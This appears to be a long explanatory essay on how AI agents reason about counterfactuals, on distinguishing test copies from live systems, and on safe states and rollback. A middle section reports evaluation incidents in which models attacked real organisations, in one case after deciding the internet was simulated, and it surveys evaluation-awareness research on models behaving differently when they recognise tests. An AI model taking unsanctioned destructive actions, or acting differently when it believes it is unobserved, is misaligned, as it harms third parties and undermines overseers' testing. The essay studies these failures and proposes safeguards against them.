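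The company could have avoided most of the inference by recording the load. If a log shows that U was 75, three servers would have been enough. But a replay of recorded traffic can include requests that the outage caused. Customers click again when a page fails, so some of Saturday's requests wouldn't have arrived if the site had stayed up.

In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) measured how much the hidden facts matter. A language model configured a mobile phone network on an operator's instructions, and the operator then asked what would have happened with different instructions. Their method inferred the network's hidden conditions from the first run and fed them into a simplified simulator. It also reused the random numbers that had selected the model's words. They compared this with rerunning everything from scratch, either on the simulator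 or on the "real" network, itself a detailed emulation.

| Method | Error in data speed | Error in delay | Best report, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92 |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8 |
| Fresh run on the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |

A rough copy with approximately the right hidden conditions beat the real system with the wrong ones. But the simulator had an advantage because it came from the same software as the "real" network and had the same layout. A copy of the cottage site would resemble the original less closely. GPT-4 judged the reports, but the errors in speed and delay don't depend on its judgement.

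Inferring the hidden facts is often the hardest step. *World Models* (2026) notes that several hidden states can explain the same observations, so the answer may have to be a range or, as with the servers, a probability. Language models also tend to make mistakes at this step. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs with a hidden variable and the output for one input, then asked what the output would have been for another. Accuracy was 25–40% lower than when the researchers revealed the variable, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini. Some models assumed a value for the hidden variable, which is much like running a fresh simulation. Newer models may do better, but an agent can avoid the risk by writing the causal model as a program and letting the program do the inference.

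### A choice still to be made

When the agent asks about Saturday, it knows that it ran two servers, and the edited copy overrides that fact. An agent that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do even before it chooses. To consider any other action, it then has to suppose something it knows to be false.

If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, ordinary conditional probability can't tell it what would happen if it did. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which in this case is zero divided by zero.

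Logic gives an answer, but it can be a bad one. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its world:

```
world:   if the agent takes 10, pay 10
         if the agent takes 5, pay 5

agent:   search for a long time for proofs of sentences like
             "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y"
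             where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
         if a proof has x greater than y, take 5
         otherwise, take 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it is plainly the worse choice. The reason is a sentence we can call S: "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0."

1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent then finds a proof and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
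2. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if I take 10, I get 0" is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.
5. The agent can prove step 4 itself, because it follows from the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove S. It finds the proof and takes 5.

The sixth step looks like cheating, and the writer of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post that sets out the proof in symbols, doubts that the argument is valid. It seems harmless for a theory to prove "if S is provable, then S", since people expect proofs to establish truths. Löb showed in 1955 that a theory such as ordinary arithmetic can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

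```
Suppose the theory proves "if S is provable, then S".
Let L be equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

1. If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then S".
2. If L is provable, so is "L is provable".
3. So if L is provable, S is provable.    (from 1 and 2)
4. So if L is provable, S is true.        (from 3 and the supposition)
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L.
6. So L is provable, and by line 4 the theory has proved S.
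```

The agent's logic is valid, but it wrongly treats S as a prediction of what taking the $10 would bring. S is true only because its first half is false, as the agent never takes the $10. Experience won't correct this mistake, because the agent never sees the payment.

The agent takes the $5 only because of how its programmer wrote the rule. If the rule were to take the $10 on finding a proof and the $5 otherwise, the same argument would make it take the $10, for an equally bad reason. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about both actions and looks for short proofs first. This agent takes the $10 here because the straightforward proof is short, but the misleading proof can be shorter in a world whose code is harder to analyse.

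The same circular reasoning can be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, two copies of this program cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, provided they can search long enough for a proof. The researchers checked their framework for such programs with the proof checker Lean.

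Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has fully explained what "if I took the $10" means to a reasoner that can predict itself. They aren't predicting that future machines will take the $5 instead, and current language models don't choose actions by searching for formal proofs. People don't get stuck on the problem. Someone who is sure to take the $10 still takes it, even though they may think they would have to be blind to take the $5.

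### Cutting the model at the choice

The agent could use Pearl's second step on a choice it hasn't made yet. It copies its causal model, cuts every link into its own decision, sets the decision to "take 10", and finds that it would get $10. It does the same for the $5 and compares the results. Its knowledge of its own code can't interfere, because the code no longer determines the decision in the edited copy. This method is causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein call the academic standard in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

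One objection is that it isn't clear where to cut the model. A detailed model of the world contains transistors but no single node for the agent's decision, and the agent may run on several machines. Some choices also take more computation and might overheat the machine, which a model with a single decision node leaves out.

A more serious objection is that one cut can miss other things that depend on the same reasoning. Suppose two identical copies of the cottage agent run on separate branches and share the hourly allowance of a map service. Each can hold back or use as much as it can get. The number of tests one copy finishes depends on both:

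| | The other copy holds back | The other copy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This copy holds back | 2 | 0 |
| This copy doesn't | 3 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other copy holds back with probability *p*, this copy expects to finish 2*p* tests if it holds back and 2*p* + 1 if it doesn't. After a cut at its own decision, *p* is the same in both cases, so it doesn't hold back. The other copy reasons the same way, so each finishes one test instead of the two it would finish if both held back.

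Many decision theorists accept this result because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the comparison includes outcomes that can't happen, since identical programs in identical situations do the same thing. Holding back can still do better on average when the copies are imperfect. If the other agent matches this one 90% of the time, whichever choice this one makes, holding back gives an average of 1.8 tests and not holding back gives 1.2.

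They prefer to change the output of the decision program wherever it runs, an idea from *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Both copies then change together, and holding back gives each of them two tests. But the agent has to recognise its own program elsewhere, even when it is written in another programming language, and work out what happens to programs that only resemble it.

The supposition that an agent chose differently is also logically impossible, because the output of a fixed program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to a world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. In that world, addition might have an exception for those two numbers, "1048" might stand for a different number, or the laws of arithmetic might have changed, and each possibility would change different things elsewhere. The post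 also quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's objection that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory answer in 2015, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019.

### Refusing to act on the proof

Another reply keeps the logic but changes how the agent uses it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent that obeys proofs about its own actions can end up taking any action, so it must be willing to defy such proofs.

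Suppose the five-and-ten agent gets an extra rule: if it ever proves that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10. An agent that takes the $10 gets $10, so "if I take 10, I get 0" can be true only if the agent doesn't take it. If the agent proved S, it could then prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would make it take the $10, and S would be false. A theory that proves only truths therefore can't prove S, provided the agent searches long enough to find the proof that triggers the rule.

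Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It starts with the best possible result and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If there is none, it moves on to the next best result. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best result, since anything follows from a falsehood. It would then take the action, contradicting the first proof, so a consistent theory has no such proof. The agent is an ideal that no one could run as a program, because it has to know when no proof exists.

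The protection also applies only when the agent reasons about itself. If the same method evaluates a simple program that always picks the lowest of three prizes, the method can prove that the program won't pick the middle prize. It may then conclude that picking the middle prize would win the top prize. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses how such agents behave when they know too much about themselves.

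Checking proofs more carefully doesn't protect an agent from spurious proofs about its own choices. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts any valid proof from an outside source. A malicious source can give it a valid proof that a bad action is best, and the proof's conclusion is true because the agent acts on it.

Defiance would be dangerous if it applied to every action. The cottage company wants its agent to be able to prove that it will never delete the live database, but that proof would then make the agent delete it. The company could restrict defiance to harmless actions, but then only those actions would have the protection.

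A milder version makes the agent occasionally act at random, so that it is never certain what it will do and sometimes sees the results of its other options. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer is an excellent judge of character. The guard may get away with a random theft because the employer can't foresee it, but the employer wouldn't hire a guard who steals habitually.

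### Treating oneself as an outside agent

An agent could also predict its own behaviour as it would a stranger's, from past conduct and without being certain. It could then consider either action without contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the map example, a copy that holds back would expect the other to hold back too, without having to find its own program in the other copy.

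But the uncertainty may be the wrong kind. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would do so only if it were damaged. If that is why it always turns left, it has never properly considered turning right. The cottage agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that it adds a third server only in emergencies, so adding one would mean there was an emergency.

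An agent can also mistake evidence about an outcome for influence over it. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if there will be no scandal and the AI will pay, or there will be a scandal and the AI will refuse. When the request arrives, paying is evidence that there will be no scandal, so the AI pays.

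But paying doesn't prevent the scandal. An AI that always refuses loses an average of $0.6 million, all of it from real scandals. An AI that always pays loses an average of $100.2 million, because it gets the request whenever there is no scandal. Cutting the model at the choice gives the right answer here, although it gave the worse result in the case of the two copies. An agent needs to distinguish things that depend on its decision program from things that are only correlated with its choice, such as the scandal.

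### How far this resembles copying

In Pearl's method, the agent works on a copy. It edits a duplicate of its causal model, and its own record still contains the two servers and the outage. The five-and-ten agent resembles one that works on the live state, because it adds "I take 10" to everything it already believes, including what it can prove about its own code. Its knowledge of its real choice then contradicts the supposition.

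But a rollback wouldn't help this agent, because it has changed nothing that needs restoring. Labeling the assumption wouldn't help either, because the assumption in "If I take 10, I get 0" is already explicit, and the agent has closed it correctly. The conditional is true, but it doesn't help the agent choose.

Isolating a copy of an agent is also different from isolating a copy of a database. An engineer can identify and disconnect the queues, caches and passwords that a database copy shares with the live site. But two copies of an agent can make matching choices without any connection between them, because they run the same program. Whether a what-if about one copy's choice should also change the other's depends partly on which decision theory is right.

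When an agent predicts its own choice, it then acts on the prediction, which affects the outcome and can make the prediction come true. Testing a script on a copied database, by contrast, doesn't change what the live database would do with the same script. If the choice comes only once, the agent also never sees the result of the action it rejected, so it can't check its prediction about that action as it could check a trial migration.

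For most of its decisions, the cottage agent can test an alternative by changing only the decision itself. Saturday's load doesn't depend on how the agent reasons about servers, so it can compare two servers with three by changing only that number. The agent needs more care when other copies of it face the same choice, or when people can anticipate what it will do. If guests learn that it gives a refund to anyone who complains twice, more of them will complain twice. The agent should then ask what would happen if it followed that policy with every guest, because a what-if about one refund would leave out the complaints that the policy encourages.

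## When an agent cannot tell a copy from the live system

Before the cottage agent deletes a table to see what breaks, it needs to know whether it is connected to the copy or the live site. It can't always find out by looking, because a perfect copy would look the same as the live site. If it mistakes the copy for the live site, it will hold back from a harmless test, but the opposite mistake may destroy real bookings. PocketOS lost its database after an agent guessed that a deletion would affect only staging.

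The problem is manageable when the agent is trying out its own change. The migration script and the booking software have to run as they would on the live site, but the company can tell the agent that it is working on a copy. This doesn't change how long the migration locks the table.

Testing the agent itself on a copy is harder, because knowing it is on a copy can change how the agent behaves. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences there. Testers therefore have a reason to make the copy convincing, but this leaves the model with little evidence to warn it if the copy is connected to something real.

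### The July 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by a partner company, Irregular, in which a model attacks a fictional company to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. It grouped these six runs into three incidents.

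A different model was involved in each incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
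- An internal research model ran tests to see whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised that it had broken into a real company's system, and it stopped.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the false statement in the prompt. It revised that account in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January. It now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards the answer that let them continue. It also regretted inferring what a model believed from what the model wrote.

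One experiment supports the change of mind. Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh instance of the same model, without the rest of the run. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% that way during the run. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% in the stretch where it was debating whether the systems were real.

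Anthropic also replayed the runs from critical points, with small edits, to see what would have stopped the models.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% went ahead | About 45% went ahead |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, just before the action | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
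| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 69% acted on the real system | 67% did |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the real system forbidding access | 69% acted on it | 23% did, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% acted on it | 0% did |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 5.5% stopped | 100% stopped |

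Clues about location did little to change the models' behavior, even when the models noticed them. With the added clues, Mythos 5 wrote far more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead just as often. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

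The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, was probably luck. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Another model has to simulate some of the results in these replays, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

### What a destructive trial is worth

Suppose a destructive trial is worth 1 to the company if it happens on a copy and costs 1,000 if it happens on the live system. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is on the live system:

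```
expected value = (1 - p) × 1  -  p × 1,000
               = 1 - 1,001p
```

The trial is worth running only if *p* is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. In general, *p* has to be below *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the benefit and *c* is the harm.

Mythos 5's own estimate was far above that limit. Anthropic paused a replay just after the model had considered whether the internet was real, and asked it how likely its target was to be real. The model answered 5%, which gives a trial like this one an expected value of about −49. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2%, still at least ten times the limit, and argued that its next step wasn't the harmful one.

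An agent could defend a much lower starting estimate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so an agent that knew only this rate should make the trial. But an agent that has just reached a public website is no longer in a typical run, and it should update:

```
odds of being live, after looking
    = odds before looking
      × (chance of seeing this on the live system
         / chance of seeing this on a copy)
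```

If an agent starts with odds of 1 to 23,500 that it is on the live system, a single observation that is 24 times as likely there as on a copy pushes *p* over the limit. An agent that starts at 5% needs evidence at least 53 times as likely on a copy as on the live system to bring *p* under the limit. It can't get that evidence on a perfect copy, because everything it sees there is equally likely on the live system, so its estimate doesn't change.

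If an agent has to work out where it is from what it can see, following the rule will make it refuse every destructive trial on a good copy, and those are the trials the company made the copy for. The company therefore has to lower *p* in a way that doesn't depend on what the agent can see.

### Marking the boundary from outside

The company can start by giving the copy its own credentials and removing every network route from the copy to the live system. Ordinary software then tries to reach the live system from inside the copy, and the agent gets the copy only if every attempt fails. Anthropic lists carefully checking all internet access beforehand as one of the measures that could have exposed its problem sooner.

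The same software can then mark the system as a copy, so that the agent can tell it from the live one. In the July incidents, the models read in their prompt that they were isolated, but nobody had made sure this was true. The software should therefore add the mark only if the checks pass, and the agent should treat any unmarked system as live. That way, if the marking software fails, the company misses a test but doesn't lose a database. The agent also mustn't be able to write the mark itself or accept one from a web page.

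A mark at the start of a long task may not be enough, given how quickly the scope reminder lost its effect on Mythos 5. The software could attach the mark to the result of every command:

```
[copy 7: no route to the live system, checked 10:02]
```

The marking software adds this line after the command has finished, so the booking software never receives it. The copy can therefore be indistinguishable from the live site to the programs under test and still be clearly labelled for the agent.

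Instructions about scope help too. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed OpenAI's model in simulated security exercises. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most often, the model acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49, which is still too many for a company to rely on that line alone.

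The model often asked for permission and always received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this message as approval. A system that can't answer a request for permission should refuse the action by default.

An agent also needs a way to give up. When Anthropic offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a configuration error stopped the command from working.

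Testers who want to keep a model unsure whether it is in a copy or the live system can't mark the copy, so they depend entirely on the barrier between the two. Sometimes they leave that barrier open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that deliberately gave agents access to the open internet, and the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers would have needed to limit what the agents could do with that access, since checking for an accidental connection wouldn't have helped.

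### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real chats and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user had a genuine need. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored highest in its family.

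These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The mix of transcripts can also change the scores and the ranking, because all the models rated real sessions with Claude as less test-like than real sessions with other models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished tests from real chats better than chance. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at most 6.1% of any model's outputs contained a hint that it suspected a test, and most of those hints were weak. The internal signal also hardly predicted which outputs would contain a hint. So when a model doesn't mention a test, a tester can't conclude that it believes the copy is the live system.

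Some models say they suspect they are being tested much more often than others. According to the review post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models.

Small flaws can reveal that a system is a copy. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated crew noticed that the sensors' clocks started at zero and that the crew had placeholder names. After the researchers fixed these and other defects, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation in any of 672 runs. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the agents stopped writing about being in a simulation.

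Making the copy more realistic may also fail to keep an agent from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. A perfect copy of the cottage site wouldn't hide the test if the agent were told to guard a secret that no cottage company would have.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

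The evidence is mixed, partly because recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. Some experiments find a clear effect on behaviour. In one, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

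In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), prompts led models to fail tests deliberately. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples, the model reasoned openly about the test, and replacing that reasoning restored the right answer. This is strong evidence that such reasoning can cause failures, but it is not strong evidence that it often does so when no prompt is designed to produce the reasoning.

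Other studies find small or inconsistent effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance rates changed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments whose effects vary in size and direction across models.

The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24–46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its abilities than when it suspected a test of its limits. Averaging over both kinds of test could easily hide the effect.

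Recognising a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the July exercise as a true simulation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The newer models reached that conclusion less often and were less likely to do harm when they reached it.

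It isn't clear how much of this improvement would carry over to live systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such tests because they were better trained or because they recognized the tests.

Testing and training agents in simulations may make them more likely to mistake a live system for a copy. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure because so many of their training environments are simulated. If a model learns to take risks in simulations, that habit is safe only as long as the model recognises every live system it encounters.

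### Working on the live state instead

An agent that knows it is working on the live state won't mistake it for a copy, but it takes a similar risk if it assumes it can undo whatever it does. If a live trial gains 1 when the undo works and loses 1,000 when it fails, the trial is worth making only if the undo fails less than once in 1,001 attempts. Few companies have tested an undo procedure often enough to know whether it is that reliable.

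An agent may also combine the two beliefs, reasoning that it is probably on a copy and can roll back if it isn't. The research model defended one of its steps as harmless and reversible while unsure what it was acting on. If the chance of being live is 5% and the undo fails 5% of the time, the chance of lasting damage is 1 in 400, still more than twice the limit. This figure assumes the two risks are independent. They probably aren't, because an agent that mistakes the live site for a copy has little reason to save a snapshot first.

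## Safe states: where a what-if may start and where it must end

Saving a snapshot before a live trial helps only if the saved state is worth returning to. If the agent takes the snapshot while the bookings table is half migrated, even a perfect rollback restores a half-migrated table. A trial should begin and end in a safe state, but engineers use that term in three ways, and a state can be safe in one sense but not in another.

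### Able to finish, under control, or known

In operating systems, a state is safe if every program can still finish. Programs can deadlock because they hold resources such as memory while requesting more. In *The mathematics behind the Banker’s Algorithm*, Dijkstra (1982) calls a pattern of loans safe if requests can be granted in a way that satisfies every current and future one within a finite time.

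In functional safety, which deals with the control systems that keep machines from hurting people, a state is safe if the hazard is under control. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), part of the international standard IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, defines it as a way of operating after a failure without unreasonable risk, according to FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. Under both definitions, equipment can be in a safe state without doing anything useful.

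In security and recovery, the state must be one the organisation knows. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* describes a control from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. The control requires a failing system to end up in a state the organisation has chosen in advance and to preserve any information the organisation has specified. The guidance mentions a "known safe state" separately, as a way to prevent injury and destruction, so a state can evidently be known without being safe.

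The cottage company could find itself in any of these states:

| State | Can every program finish? | Is harm under control? | Is the state known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents on an isolated copy are waiting for each other's locks. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company has restored Sunday's snapshot, which reopens the account of an employee it dismissed for theft on Monday. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The site works after an hour of hurried repairs that nobody wrote down. | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | No |

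Even within functional safety, the safe state depends on the machine. A factory press is generally safe once it stops. Its designers can make it *fail-safe*, which Los Alamos National Laboratory defines as reaching a safe state, and staying there, when a component loses power. An aircraft in flight would not be safe with everything switched off, because it has to keep flying under control until it lands. IEC notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment, and that the equipment may pass through intermediate safe states before reaching the final one.

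Pausing new bookings on the booking site prevents most kinds of damage, but shutting the site down completely would leave tonight's guests locked out of their cottages if they get their door codes from it.

A trial should start from a state that is safe in all three senses. If the trial goes wrong and can't end in such a state, the company should control the harm first, because it can sort out a deadlock or an undocumented setting later. STRATUS keeps a repair unless the measured severity rises. This rule doesn't guarantee safety in any of the three senses, since a badly broken system may stay badly broken.

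### The banker's algorithm

Dijkstra's method for making sure that every program can finish is a what-if. It treats the system as a banker who lends out units of a resource. Dijkstra described it in *Cooperating sequential processes*, which he finalised in 1965, according to *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra (1930–2002)*.

Each customer tells the banker in advance the most units it will ever need at once, and returns everything when it finishes. When a customer asks for another unit, the banker checks whether every customer could still finish after the loan. If so, the banker lends the unit, and otherwise the customer waits.

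Suppose the cottage company's database service allows 12 branches at a time, and three agents share them. Three branches are free.

| Agent | Holds | May need in total | May still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The banker assumes the worst, which is that every agent will ask for its full amount before it gives anything back:

```
free: 3
B may ask for 2  ->  it can finish and return its 2  ->  free: 5
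A may ask for 5  ->  it can finish and return its 5  ->  free: 10
C may ask for 7  ->  it can finish and return its 2  ->  free: 12
```

All 12 branches come back, so the state is safe. Now C asks for one more. If it got the branch, C would hold three and might ask for another six:

```
free: 2
B may ask for 2  ->  it can finish and return its 2  ->  free: 4
A may ask for 5  ->  not enough
C may ask for 6  ->  not enough
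```

The banker makes C wait, although three branches are free, because after lending C the branch, the banker could no longer guarantee that everyone would finish. The loan wouldn't cause a deadlock straight away, and A might need only seven branches. If A had asked for the branch instead, the banker would have lent it. A would then hold six and might ask for four more, and exactly four would be free once B had finished.

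The banker needs only one attempt to find an order in which every customer can finish, even though three customers have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Dijkstra proved that if one attempt gets stuck, every attempt will. A customer who finishes only adds to the free units, so letting that customer go first never hurts the others. For ten customers, the search takes at most 55 comparisons.

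L. Zwanenburg found another shortcut. The banker can stop checking as soon as the customer who asked is able to finish. Once that customer has returned everything, the others are as well off as if the banker had never lent the extra unit, and the banker already knew that the state before the loan was safe.

The guarantee holds only if customers state their maximum need in advance and eventually return what they borrow. An agent exploring migrations doesn't know how many branches it will need, and one stuck in a loop never returns them. The surrounding software therefore has to cap each agent's branches and set a time limit. But stopping a program halfway wastes all the computing already spent on it, which Dijkstra wanted to avoid.

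### A trial loan in the live tables

Dijkstra's program runs the banker's check partly on the live tables, though it could run the whole check on a copy. It enters the new loan in the shared tables, then runs the check with working variables that track the free units and who can finish. If the result is unsafe, it removes the loan. Stanislaus State (2007) teaches a version for several kinds of resource that also uses working copies for the check. Besides entering the loan in the shared tables, textbook versions commonly deduct the unit from the shared count of free units.

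This works only if nobody else uses the tables during the check. Suppose B asks for a branch while C's trial loan is in the tables, leaving two branches marked free. Lending one to B would leave one free. B could still finish, which would bring the number free to four, but A may need five and C six, so the banker makes B wait. B's request would be safe without C's trial loan, which will be removed from the tables a moment later.

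B may wait forever. Dijkstra's program reconsiders waiting customers only when somebody returns a unit. If the banker here does the same, and A borrows one branch and then asks for another, A has to wait along with B and C. Two branches are free, the most B can need, but no agent is running to return a branch and prompt the banker to look again. The banker has caused the kind of standstill the algorithm is meant to prevent.

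Undoing the trial loan can also go wrong. The banker might save the free count of three before the trial and restore it afterwards. If B finishes during the check and returns its two branches, five are free, but the tables show three. A may need five, so the banker keeps it waiting even though enough branches are free. The cottage company would lose its 10:04 booking in the same way if it restored an old snapshot. Dijkstra's program avoids this by reversing only its own change, subtracting one from C's loan, which leaves other customers' changes in place.

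The program prevents both problems by locking the tables until the check is over, which is reasonable because the check is so short. If the check took ten minutes, like an agent's trial, the banker would do better to run it on a copy of the tables and then lend the unit only if the live tables hadn't changed.

### Testing the way back

Before every loan, the banker checks that everyone will still be able to finish. An agent on the live system should similarly check before each step that it will still be able to restore the earlier state afterwards. A restore that worked in a test at 9:00 may be useless at 10:07 if the site has since accepted a four-night stay that the old layout can't store.

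The company should test and time the undo on a copy, using the same script and permissions as in the real trial. One success shows that the undo can work, but not how often it will. It takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the undo meets the earlier limit of one failure in 1,001 attempts. An automatic hourly test would reach that number in about four months, if nothing important changed in the meantime. For most companies, it is easier to make a failed undo less harmful, for example by keeping the old tables up to date alongside the new ones.

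In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, and somebody usually has to put it back at the start after each attempt. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and another to return the robot to the start. The return policy also estimated how likely the robot was to get back after its next action, and if the estimate was too low, the robot turned back early. In simulations, this reduced both manual resets and actions the robot couldn't reverse.

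Later researchers looked for other ways to recognise irreversible changes. Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), trained a network to guess which of two observations came first. If the order is hard to guess, the change is probably reversible. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie and colleagues trained agents to avoid irreversible states and to call a person if they entered one.

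Snapshots like DeltaBox's have made learned resets unnecessary for much of what software agents do. Estimates of reversibility, such as POLAR's, are still useful for changes that a snapshot can't undo. They are a good reason to refuse a step but a poor reason to approve one, because they are least reliable for actions unlike any the model has seen.

### A trial that ends by itself

An engineer who enters a wrong setting on a network router can lose the connection needed to correct it. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a remedy in which the device applies the new configuration but returns to the previous one unless somebody confirms the change within a set time, ten minutes by default. The rollback happens even if nobody notices the problem or is able to reach the device.

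The cottage company could do the same with its booking page. At the end of the trial, software outside the agent would switch the page back to the old tables unless it had received confirmation. The confirmation should depend on measurements by ordinary software, such as how fast the page loads and whether both sets of tables contain the same bookings. The agent's report isn't enough, since a mistaken agent would confirm a bad change.

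Car engineers have a useful way to choose the time limit. A car that develops a fault can't always reach a safe state at once, so it may first go into what ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) calls emergency operation. That can count as safe because it lasts only a limited time, and the limit is the longest the car can go on like this without unreasonable risk. For a live trial, the company also has to leave time for the recovery:

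```
longest trial = how long the company can tolerate the harm
                - how long the rollback takes
                - how long it takes to pause bookings if the rollback fails
```

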